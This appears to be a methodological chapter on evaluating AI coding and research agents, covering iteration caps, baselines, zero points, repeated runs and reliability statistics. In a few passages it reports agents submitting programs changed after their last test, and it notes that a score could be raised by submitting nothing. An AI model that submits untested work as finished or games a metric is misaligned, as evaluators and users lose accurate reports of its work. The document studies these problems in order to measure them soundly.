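The weaker OpenCode agent did best with a budget of one. With unlimited use, long test outputs filled its limited context, and it often submitted no change at all. A lower cap can raise the score for a model like that.

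### From short programs to experiments

These results apply only partly to experiments. An agent can often fix a bug by reading the code, but it has to run the experiment to measure a classifier's accuracy. Lin and colleagues' finding is therefore no reason to limit the runs that produce the measurements. They restrict their conclusions to SWE-bench-style bug fixing and note that work such as making code faster may need execution.

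The feedback also differs. In Arimbur's study, the error messages came from the same tests that decided whether the program was correct, but an agent running a new experiment has no such tests. It still gets an error message when its program crashes, so the results on syntax errors and undefined names probably carry over fairly well. But if the program evaluates a model on its own training data, the agent gets a plausible number and no error.

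Longer programs can also change how success rises with the number of iterations. The programs in CodeScientist averaged 506 lines. If a program has ten bugs and each crash reveals one, it will not succeed until the tenth iteration. An evaluator who relied on the finding that two iterations bring most of the gain would stop this run with eight bugs left.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, come closer to experimental work. Their 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small pieces to calculate, for example, how a plate bends. Agents built on six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in two harnesses and had to write their own tests. Each run could use up to 200 iterations, two million tokens and two hours. The 1,020 runs ended as follows:

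| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Correct submission | 677 |
| Incorrect submission | 249 |
| Token limit | 91 |
| Time limit | 1 |
| Stopped without submitting | 2 |
| Iteration limit | 0 |

The iteration limit never took effect, so raising it would have changed nothing. Nearly three-quarters of the failures were incorrect programs that the agent had chosen to submit. In 28.5% of these, the agent's tests contained the same mistake as its code. In 15 cases, the agent submitted a program that it had changed after its last test.

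Being able to run and revise code helped on these tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 33% of runs when it had to answer in a single reply, and in 66% with the simpler of the two harnesses. But some results got worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single-reply runs, but with the OpenHands harness it used up its tokens in all five runs and submitted nothing.

IDE-Bench shows why evaluators shouldn't base an iteration cap on the typical run. Three-quarters of its runs ended within 30 iterations, and most successes came between iterations 5 and 35. Mateega and colleagues therefore suggest a basic cap of 30, with up to 100 for promising runs. Yet the median run with Claude Opus 4.5 used all 100 iterations, and that model solved 84% of tasks on its first attempt. Many of its runs must have passed despite reaching the cap, because the evaluators graded the code as it stood at that point.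 A cap of 30 would probably have lowered Opus 4.5's score far more than that of a model whose runs are usually short. Extending only the promising runs also requires a rule for identifying them, which could favour one style of work.

### Revising a program or starting again

An agent with iterations left can keep revising its program or discard it and write a new one. The better choice depends on whether the problem lies in the program or in the task.

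Suppose that 32% of first drafts are beyond repair, and that each iteration has a 20% chance of fixing any other draft. One run of 25 iterations then succeeds 68% of the time. Two independent runs of 12 iterations succeed at least once 87% of the time, because the second draft may be fixable even if the first was not. But if instead 32% of the *ideas* are impossible to carry out, a new draft of the same idea also fails, and two runs still succeed only 68% of the time.

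A study with several runs per idea, such as CodeScientist, can help explain why runs reach the cap on debugging iterations. If these runs are concentrated on a few ideas, those ideas are probably too hard for the agent. If they are spread across many ideas that succeeded in other runs, starting again would probably help.

Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts on nine of their models. They kept the total at six attempts, but at a point chosen from each model's decay curve, they cleared the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. Accuracy rose in 16 of 18 comparisons (two restart points per model). Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%, and some models also used fewer tokens. The gains suggest that decay occurs partly because models get stuck on bad drafts, and not only because the remaining problems are harder. However, the restart points were chosen and tested on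 the same set of problems, and several of the gains amount to one or two problems.

Arimbur compared up to four rounds of repair with sampling five independent programs, a method that can also serve as a baseline for more elaborate agents. Repair used fewer tokens in the published counts, but it stopped as soon as a program passed, while independent sampling always generated all five. The last column estimates the most tokens independent sampling would have used if it had also stopped at the first success. The estimate assumes that the first sampled program passes as often as the first attempt in the repair test, and that all programs are about the same length.

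| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by independent programs | Tokens | Tokens if stopped at first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 66,000 |

With that correction, writing independent programs is probably cheaper than repair for all four models, though repair solves slightly more problems for two of them. Arimbur also used different sampling settings for the two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the error messages.

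For experiments, though, repairing a program can take less computing time than starting again. If a program trains a model for 80 minutes and then crashes while drawing a graph, a repair takes seconds if the program saved the model, while starting again takes another 80 minutes. But each iteration uses more tokens as the conversation grows, and restarting clears the conversation. An evaluator who compares the two strategies should therefore give them the same total budget in money or computing time, including what the abandoned drafts used, rather than the same number of iterations.

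### What to log

For each iteration, the evaluator should record the start and end times, the tokens and computing time used, whether it was part of a pilot or the full experiment, and the type of any error. The harness should also save each iteration's program and output so that the evaluator can grade every version later without showing the agent the result. The published report should define an iteration and give the distribution of iterations used, since an average of 16 could come from runs that all stopped near 16 or from a mix of very short and very long runs.

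Each run also needs one recorded reason for stopping, because different reasons call for different responses:

| Reason for stopping | What to check next |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted | Whether the result is correct; if it isn't, a higher cap won't help |
| Iteration cap | Whether runs were still succeeding in the last few iterations |
| Time cap | Whether the agent was debugging or waiting for a sound experiment to finish |
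| Token or cost cap | Whether long outputs used up the budget |
| The agent gave up | Whether a fresh start succeeds |
| Fault in the harness or sandbox | Nothing about the agent; repair the fault and repeat the run |

To show success as a function of the cap, the evaluator counts the runs still in play at the start of iteration *t*, called *n*ₜ, and the runs that first succeed in that iteration, *s*ₜ. The estimated success rate with a cap of *c* iterations is

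$$S(c) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{c}\left(1 - \frac{s_t}{n_t}\right)$$

*n*ₜ excludes runs that another limit has already stopped. It still includes runs that ended with a wrong submission, because a higher cap would not have made them succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed in the first iteration and the time cap stops another 10. If 14 of the remaining 70 succeed in the second iteration, the raw success rate is 34%, but the estimated rate with only an iteration cap is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. This assumes that the runs stopped by the time cap would have done as well as the others. If slow experiments are also harder to debug, the estimate is too high, so the evaluator should plot the raw rate beside it.

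As with time limits, the curve can't show how agents would work if they knew about a lower cap. To measure how they perform under a cap of five debugging iterations, an evaluator has to run them with that cap.

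## Choosing baselines and reporting them

After setting the limits, the evaluator needs something to compare the agent's score with. An accuracy of 70% is a good result if the best simple method gets 40% and a poor one if it gets 75%. Each kind of baseline supports a different claim about the agent:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Trivial prediction, such as always guessing the average | Did the agent get anything useful out of the data? |
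| Backbone model alone, answering directly | Do the tools and experiments help? |
| Existing code, rerun under the same budget | Is the agent's code better than the code it started from? |
| Repeated independent sampling | Does the agent's search do better than many separate attempts? |
| Minimal coding agent | Does a more elaborate harness help? |
| Human expert | Would a person do better under the same conditions? |
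| Published best result | Has the agent improved on the scientific literature? |

Evaluators usually need several baselines, because a result that looks like a success against one can fall far short of another. On the astronomy questions in Wiedmann and colleagues' study, agents averaged 68.5%, slightly more than the published specialist model's 67.1% but well below the 96.7% that the backbone model scored alone. The backbone model alone also did better on a set of medical exam questions, scoring 94% compared with 49% for the best valid run.

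### Choosing the zero point

The main score in Wiedmann and colleagues' study, *G*, is the share of the gap between the backbone model and the specialist model that the agent closed. A weak baseline makes this gap wide and the agent's share of it large, as on the task of estimating redshifts from galaxy images. There the backbone model alone had an *R*² of −2.701, which means that its squared error was 3.7 times that of always guessing the average. The specialist model scored 0.753. Someone who ignored the images and always guessed the average would score 0, and would close

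$$\frac{0 - (-2.701)}{0.753 - (-2.701)} = \frac{2.701}{3.454} = 78\%$$

of the gap. The agents' average score was below that:

| | *R*² | Share of gap, zero at backbone alone | Share of gap, zero at guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | −2.701 | 0 | −3.59 |
| Agents with no extra information, 20 minutes | −0.713 | 0.58 | −0.95 |
| All finished agent runs | −0.109 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
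| Always guessing the average | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Specialist model | 0.753 | 1 | 1 |

On the published scale, the agents seem to do about as well on galaxies (0.75) as on promoters (0.84) and RNA folding (0.85). Moving the zero point turns the good result on galaxies into a failure, but it hardly changes the other two scores because the backbone model scored close to a trivial prediction on those tasks.

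Wiedmann and colleagues guard against this by separately checking whether each run beat the trivial prediction by a set margin (0.25 on this task). More than half of the finished galaxy runs (53.8%) failed this check. The choice of zero point does not change how agents rank within a task, because it rescales every score in the same way, but it does affect averages over several tasks. An evaluator can avoid the problem by setting the zero point at the trivial prediction or the backbone model, whichever scores higher.

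*G*, the share of the gap between baseline and reference that the agents close, also fails when the reference is worse than the baseline. On the astronomy questions, *G* would be 95% even though the agents did worse than the baseline. Wiedmann and colleagues leave *G* undefined for those questions and report accuracy instead.

### Existing code under the same conditions

When the agent starts from working code, that code is an obvious baseline. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows the baseline and the submission to differ only in their source code.

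Their benchmark has ten research repositories, each with a different method of training or adjusting a model. The agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the code, and it can submit only its code, so it can't include things like a model it trained along the way. The evaluators then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result. As in FrontierCS 2, they also rerun the original code with the same hardware, 12-hour limit and grading.

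On a scale where the original code scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the average over 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, so it would have done better to submit the code unchanged. Some of these shortfalls are too small to mean much. For example, on one programming task, the original code had a raw score of 0.127 and several submissions scored 0.125 or 0.126.

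The rule equalises the final run but not the preparation. Each agent had four hours to adapt the code to this hardware and time limit, and nobody did the same for the original. Chi and colleagues had an LLM classify the changes in 263 submissions. In 141, the agent changed only settings of the run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved model to keep. An ordinary automatic search over the original code's settings might have found many of the same improvements. Chi and colleagues cite an earlier test in which standard search methods of this kind did better than an agent's edits to a training script. Giving such a search the same four hours would make a useful second baseline.

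Other gains clearly went beyond tuning. One repository trains a model by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles, and the model trained with the original code solved 17% of them. Several agents reached 100% by generating puzzles, labelling each step with the best move and training the model to imitate those moves.

The choice of scale can also change a score substantially. One task involves removing connections from a language model and measuring its perplexity, which falls as the model predicts text better and equals 1 for perfect prediction. One submission cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the distance to 1. Measured by the model's average prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the same submission covered only 30% of the distance to perfect prediction. Chi and colleagues use the 30% figure. No model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so a perfect score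 is impossible on this task, and a low average score doesn't mean that the agents missed large improvements.

### Repeated sampling against a complex search

Some agents improve a program by evolution, in which an LLM rewrites earlier programs and a selection rule favours those that score well or differ from the rest. Such systems can have thousands of lines of code and dozens of settings. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether they do better than simply asking the model many times.

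The two simple baselines were independent sampling and sequential sampling. Independent sampling sends the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates programs in rounds of 20, adds three of the earlier programs to the prompt for each new round, and starts over after ten rounds. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran without an error, regardless of score.

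The comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system, on nine mathematical problems from the work on AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind. In one problem, the program must pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem, used Gemini 2.5 models and received the same prompt, which contained little mathematical advice.

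| | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. If ties count for ShinkaEvolve instead, it matched or beat independent sampling on seven problems and sequential sampling on five. Sequential sampling therefore performed about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling performed slightly worse. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem because they can run many programs at once, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

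The team's budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. A second run could easily have changed close results such as the one on circle packing, where ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and sequential sampling 2.63590. So the experiment gives no sign that ShinkaEvolve's added complexity helps on these problems, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Independent sampling has a practical advantage as a baseline: one large batch shows how well any smaller budget would have done. If *c* of *n* programs match the rival's score, the chance that a random selection of *k* programs contains at least one of them is

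$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 matching programs among 2,000 and enough money for 500, the chance is 94%.

### Prompts, problem formulations and tuning

ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for circle packing contains expert hints: the best known result, advice to mix circle sizes, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three with the plain prompt. If the hints made no difference, a split this favourable to them would still occur one time in five, so this part of the evidence is weak.

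ShinkaEvolve's hints made both sampling methods worse, lowering the best sum of radii from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Independent sampling had earlier matched ShinkaEvolve's result when given a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote their hints to correct that system's typical mistakes. If so, giving every method the same prompt doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one method better than the others. An evaluator can run each method with both a neutral prompt and its own preferred prompt, and report both results.

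The problem's formulation can matter even more. In another of the nine problems, the program chooses a few coefficients that define a function, and a lower score is better. All three methods improved the previous best score from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The team then allowed more coefficients and rewrote the function in a numerically more stable form, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This human change improved the score about twenty times as much as the search had. Comparing an agent that uses the new formulation with a baseline that uses the old one would mostly measure the effect of the formulation.

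Baselines also need tuning. At its default settings, ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with simple sampling, so the team adjusted it, mainly by limiting how long the model reasoned before each reply. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs. OpenEvolve, another evolution system, crashed on three of the nine problems, but the crashes reflect its compatibility with the test setup more than the quality of its method.

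### Agent design and Kaggle competitions

Gideoni and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on agent design, where a program specifies a series of up to ten LLM calls for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search method tried dozens of designs on the 2024 questions, and the team tested its best design on the 2025 questions. They compared these winners with a very simple design that asks the model each question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

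All the search methods lost to this majority vote on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from 2024 to 2025, while the majority vote's fell by only about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the searches had also picked designs that had scored well by luck, since each design had been tested on only 30 questions, three times each. After ten repetitions, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling had indistinguishable accuracy.

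One remedy that takes little compute is to test every design briefly and then retest the best fifth more thoroughly. With this change, independent sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Without the majority vote as a baseline, readers could have mistaken any of the earlier designs for a discovery.

The team compared sequential and independent sampling with AIDE, an agent built for such tasks, on ten of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Each method had 24 hours, the same GPU and the same backbone model. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, and each won five medals. Independent sampling beat AIDE on two and won three medals. The sampling methods were less simple here because first drafts almost never ran, so the team had to add a step that debugged each program until it ran. A fair baseline on such tasks therefore needs at least a debugging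 step.

### When a more elaborate search wins

A strong baseline is informative only if a better method can beat it. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Fork-and-Flush*. They noticed that separate runs of the same agent on the same problem often got stuck at very different scores; on one task, eight runs ended between 68 and 100.

One method starts four agents and lets the best one continue alone. After a third of the budget, it copies that agent's files to four new agents with empty conversations, gives each a small share of the budget and again keeps the best. It repeats this after two-thirds. On 13 long tasks, with equal spending for every method, its average normalised score was 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four independent runs and 0.47 for a single long run.

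Cai and colleagues also tested the method's parts separately on 11 of the tasks. A single run scored 0.45, clearing the conversation alone gave 0.55, copying to several agents alone gave 0.57, and both together gave 0.71. This makes it more likely that the method itself caused the gain. The normalised scale exaggerates some differences, though. On one cache-optimisation task, the raw averages were 26.90 for the single run, 26.93 for the best of four and 27.04 for the full method.

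The result fits with the one on mathematical problems better than it first seems. These runs cost about $60 to $1,000 each and lasted up to several days, so an agent had much more time to get stuck than it would with $20. The winning method is also fairly simple. Evaluators should therefore rerun the sampling baseline when they raise the budget, rather than assume it stays competitive.

### A minimal coding agent

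The simplest serious baseline for a new harness is a single coding session with little scaffolding. Brilliantov and colleagues built one, called Malena, and compared it with four published harnesses on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Each of the five had the same backbone model, 24 hours and one GPU.

Malena runs in one session for the whole 24 hours. If the model stops early, it receives a short message with the time left and an instruction to continue. Malena has tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background. The rival harnesses add components such as a search tree over candidate programs or a coordinator that assigns ideas to other agents.

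With GLM 5.2 as the backbone model, Malena won a medal on 62.5% of competitions on average, and the best rival, AiScientist, on 47.1%. The other backbone models gave a less one-sided picture:

| Backbone model | Malena | Best rival | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 47.1% (AiScientist) | +15.4 (8.7 to 21.9) |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% (Arbor) | 0.0 (−5.6 to 5.6) |
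| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% (Arbor) | −5.6 (−13.3 to 2.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | 22.2% (MLEvolve) | −4.4 (−10.0 to 1.1) |

No harness had a statistically clear lead over the plain session in medals with any model. With Gemma, the weakest of the four models, MLEvolve had a clear lead of 10.5 points in average percentile. The results are good evidence that strong models don't need these harnesses, but much weaker evidence that a plain session is better than all of them.

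The team also used GLM 5.2 to test most variants of Malena, on 29 of the same 30 competitions. The standard version won medals on 59.4% of competitions. Adding automatic reminders of the time reduced this to 48.9%, and removing the tools for background jobs and for checking time and hardware reduced it to 50.6%. Two minimal agents can therefore differ by about ten points, so "a minimal coding agent" doesn't fully describe a baseline. Some of Malena's lead with GLM 5.2 may also come from its developers' familiarity with that combination.

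Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have put more work into their own agent, and describe what they did for the others. Some calls from MLEvolve and ScienceFlow to GLM 5.2 failed until the team fixed the connection. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned for so long before each reply that MLEvolve completed few steps of its search. Lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to medium raised MLEvolve's medal rate on ten competitions from 0% to 25%, so testing it only at the maximum setting would have greatly understated its performance. Several changes to Arbor and ScienceFlow made no clear difference. The team describes no such tests for AiScientist, the strongest competing agent with GLM 5.2.

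The team also ran three of the agents on 40 tasks from NatureBench, with eight hours per run instead of the usual four. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the agent surpassed the published result by the benchmark's margin:

| Backbone model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Malena's and AiScientist's scores are too close to show which agent is better. MLEvolve's low score is harder to interpret, because the benchmark counts each agent's best graded submission. MLEvolve asked for a median of 8 gradings per run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist, so it had fewer chances to get a high score by luck.

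On the Kaggle competitions, most agents' scores levelled off after five to ten hours, and later gains came mostly in occasional jumps. AiScientist with GLM 5.2 was an exception. It trailed for most of the run but caught up considerably in the last four hours, so a 12-hour limit would have made it look worse.

Malena's simple design also raises its token cost, because it resends its whole growing conversation at every step. With GLM 5.2, a run cost an estimated $12.12 in tokens, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. These estimates assume that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently read. A day on the GPU adds $24 to $85 to either run, so Malena's total cost is 12% to 39% higher than AiScientist's. With Kimi K3, whose output text costs more, MLEvolve was the most expensive.

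The other limitations that Brilliantov and colleagues list affect the comparison less. The models may have memorized public Kaggle solutions, but a search for copied code checked 924,750 pairs, each matching one of Malena's programs with a public solution, and flagged none. Each agent had only three or four runs per competition, too few to measure small differences. The team also tested few ways of coordinating several agents, so a well-designed group might still beat a single session.

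### Human experts

A comparison with people is fair only if the people and the agents work under similar conditions. The most obvious condition is time, and the leader in METR's early comparison changed between two and eight hours. Even when the hours are equal, a person who works two eight-hour days can leave a model training overnight, but an agent with a 16-hour limit can't. The evaluator should therefore record working time and computing time separately. A comparison at equal cost can also give a different answer from one at equal time. If an expert costs $100 an hour, one eight-hour attempt costs as much as 8 to 22 of the 24-hour Malena runs.

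People and agents should also have the same data, starting code, hardware and web access. Comparisons with old competition results often break this rule. Kaggle's 2012 contest on detecting insults, held years before modern language models, had a gold-medal threshold of 0.833. All three methods in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison beat that, scoring between 0.846 and 0.914, which shows progress since 2012 but not an advantage over people working today. Evaluators must also decide whether the people may use AI. Banning it lets evaluators measure what a person can do alone, but few programmers now work that way. If AI is allowed, the baseline is a person with an assistant, and the report should name the assistant.

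Evaluators should define expertise before the test begins. A specialist in protein folding and a good general programmer would set very different baselines for the RNA task. The Kaggle median is a weaker baseline than it sounds because anyone can enter and many people do so casually. The baseline also depends on whether the evaluator reports the typical person's result or the best one. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a task, the best of three will solve it 66% of the time. An agent compared with the best of three experts should also get three attempts, with the same method of choosing among them.

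*Incentives* affect how hard people try. Someone paid a fixed fee has little reason to spend the last three hours on a small improvement, while an agent will usually continue until its budget runs out or it judges the work finished. Paying people a bonus based on the metric the agent is told to improve makes their effort more comparable to the agent's. Some people will still give up, and excluding them makes the human average too high, just as excluding unfinished runs can inflate an agent's average.

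A published best result can't replace this kind of test, because it shows what specialists achieved but usually not how long they took or how many attempts they made.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison only if the evaluator describes the baseline as fully as the agent. The table below does this for Malena and AiScientist with GLM 5.2. The intervals cover variation between runs on these 30 competitions, so they don't show how the agents would perform on other competitions.

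| | Malena | AiScientist |
|---|---|---|
| Type of baseline | Minimal coding agent | Published harness |
| Who ran it | Its own developers | Malena's developers |
| Tuning | Several variants tested, mostly on the same competitions | Check that it worked with GLM 5.2; no tests of other settings reported |
| Prompt | Its own | Its own, as released |
| Budget per run | 24 hours, one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores | The same |
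| Runs | Three or four per competition | The same |
| Cost per run | $12.12 in tokens, plus $24 to $85 for the GPU | $1.95 in tokens, plus the same for the GPU |
| Medal rate, self-selection (95% interval) | 62.5% (58.3 to 66.7) | 47.1% (42.3 to 52.2) |

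## Repeating runs and reporting uncertainty

The medal rates for Malena and AiScientist come with intervals because an agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation across twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token). It ran each combination ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, at least as large as many published improvements.

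### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation between runs comes from the model's sampling. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B generated the same 93 tokens before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs used temperature 0, at which the model should always pick the most likely token. But rounding errors on the graphics card vary with factors such as how the server groups requests, and they can change a token, which can redirect the whole run.

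Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the result the evaluator is trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

*Training noise* comes from randomness in the experiment. A training script usually starts from random weights and shuffles its data, so the same submission can score differently when the evaluator runs it again. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared methods of shrinking language models, using five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). In five of eight comparisons, which method was better depended on the seed.

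*Small test sets* add an error that repeating the run can't remove, because every run faces the same examples. If an agent's true accuracy is *p* and the test set has *n* examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a model with 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems. The galaxy task described earlier has only 20 images.

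Hardware load matters whenever there is a time limit. Agents that share a machine slow down each other's training jobs and so complete fewer experiments. If an evaluator tests one agent on a quiet weekend and another on a busy Monday, the difference in load can be mistaken for a difference in ability. Alternating runs of the two agents on the same machines prevents this.

An agent may finish in some runs but not in others. This happened with 42% of configurations in the factorial experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, which ran each configuration five times.

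### Completion rate and score

Leaving unfinished runs out of the average can reverse a comparison, as Wiedmann and colleagues' main results show. *G* is again the share of the gap between the backbone model and the specialist model that the agent closed:

| Task | Completion rate | Average *G*, finished runs | Average *G*, unfinished runs as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 89.3% | 0.844 | 0.75 |
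| Galaxies | 76.3% | 0.750 | 0.57 |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 0.854 | 0.53 |

The agents did best on RNA folding when only finished runs were counted, but worst on it when unfinished runs were included. Leaving out unfinished runs can also reverse the ranking of two agents if one of them submits only when the work has gone well.

The last column depends on the score given to unfinished runs. A *G* of 0 means no improvement on the backbone model alone. If the evaluator averaged the raw *R*² on the galaxy task instead, 0 would be the score for always guessing the average redshift. Finished runs averaged −0.109, so an agent could raise its average by submitting nothing. To prevent this, the evaluator can set a minimum score for all submissions and give unfinished runs that score. Percentile ranks already have a minimum of 0. In *MLE-World*, three of six agents never produced a valid submission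 for a competition on bird recordings, and the lowest average percentile in that competition was 0.

Evaluators should report the completion rate and the average score of the finished runs separately. An agent that often runs out of time may only need a longer limit, but one that finishes with poor results probably needs a better method.

### How many runs make a comparison reliable

The number of runs needed depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences. Let *B* be the variance between the true averages of different configurations, and *W* the variance between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging *k* runs reduces the noise to *W*/*k*. The share of the remaining variance that reflects real differences is called the reliability:

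$$\rho_k = \frac{B}{B + W/k}$$

In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, configurations explained 46.1% of the variance among single runs that had clearly beaten a trivial prediction. With *B* = 0.461 and *W* = 0.539, the formula becomes

$$\rho_k = \frac{0.461k}{1 + 0.461(k-1)}, \qquad \rho_5 = \frac{2.305}{2.844} = 0.81$$

Among all finished runs, including those that failed to beat the trivial prediction, configurations explained only 39.4%:

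| Runs per configuration | Reliability, runs that beat the trivial prediction | Reliability, all finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

A common threshold is 0.8, which takes five runs in the first case and seven in the second.

Five runs aren't always enough. The configurations in this experiment differed a lot, since some prompts contained a full recipe and others only the task. On the astronomy questions, nearly every run used the same specialist model, so the configurations barely differed, and reaching 0.8 would take 54 runs. Comparing two versions of the same agent is probably closer to the astronomy case.

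Even with a reliability of 0.81, any one configuration's average can be very uncertain. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval from five runs extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average. On promoters and RNA folding, the typical interval extended about 13% of the distance between the trivial prediction and the specialist model. On galaxies it extended 92% of that distance, or about 0.69 in *R*², so a configuration averaging 0.1 could be much worse than the trivial prediction or nearly as good as the specialist.

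To compare two agents, the evaluator can work backwards from the smallest difference that matters. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of the whole benchmark and δ is the true difference, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. The median σ in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These numbers cover only the noise from rerunning the same tasks.

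### Average run, best run, at least one success, success every time

Four common ways of summarising repeated runs can give very different impressions of the same agent. In the invented results that follow, one agent makes four runs on each of four tasks. A score of at least 0.70 is a success, and unfinished runs count as 0.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Best | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
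| A | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 4 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | Unfinished | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Unfinished | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average run | (0.81 + 0.65 + 0.40 + 0.21)/4 | 0.52 |
| Best of four | (0.84 + 0.74 + 0.76 + 0.34)/4 | 0.67 |
| At least one success in four | Tasks A, B and C | 75% |
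| Success every time in four | Task A only | 25% |

The average score across runs estimates what a user can expect from one attempt. The share of tasks solved at least once is useful when the user can easily and reliably recognise a correct answer, for example with a proof checker. The share solved in every run is more relevant for an agent that works unattended.

The last two measures mean nothing without the number of attempts. If *c* of *m* runs on a task succeeded, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is

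$$\binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}$$

and the formula given earlier for independent sampling covers at least one success. With two attempts instead of four, the invented agent succeeds at least once on 58% of tasks and both times on 29%.

Because tasks differ in difficulty, the average success rate is not enough to work out how many tasks an agent will solve at least once in several attempts, or how many it will solve every time. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so it solved some tasks reliably and others almost never.

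Reporting only the best run favours agents whose scores vary more. With normally distributed scores, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 would have an average best score of about 68.5, while one that averages 65 with a standard deviation of 2 would have 66.7. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues report the best of three rounds, chosen using the test data.

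### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

Under self-selection, the agent submits the candidate with the best validation score. That score is usually too high because it partly reflects luck, and the agent may have rejected a better candidate that scored lower by chance. Evaluators should use the submitted candidate's hidden test result as the main score, which corrects the overestimate but not the agent's choice of candidate.

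That loss can be larger when the candidates use different validation data. Brilliantov and colleagues compared self-selection with oracle selection, which picks the candidate that did best on the hidden test set. Oracle selection was better by 1.9 percentile points when the candidates came from a single long session and by 6.8 points when they came from independent sessions. They suspect the gap was larger for independent sessions because each one designed its own validation split, so the scores were not comparable, but they did not test this.

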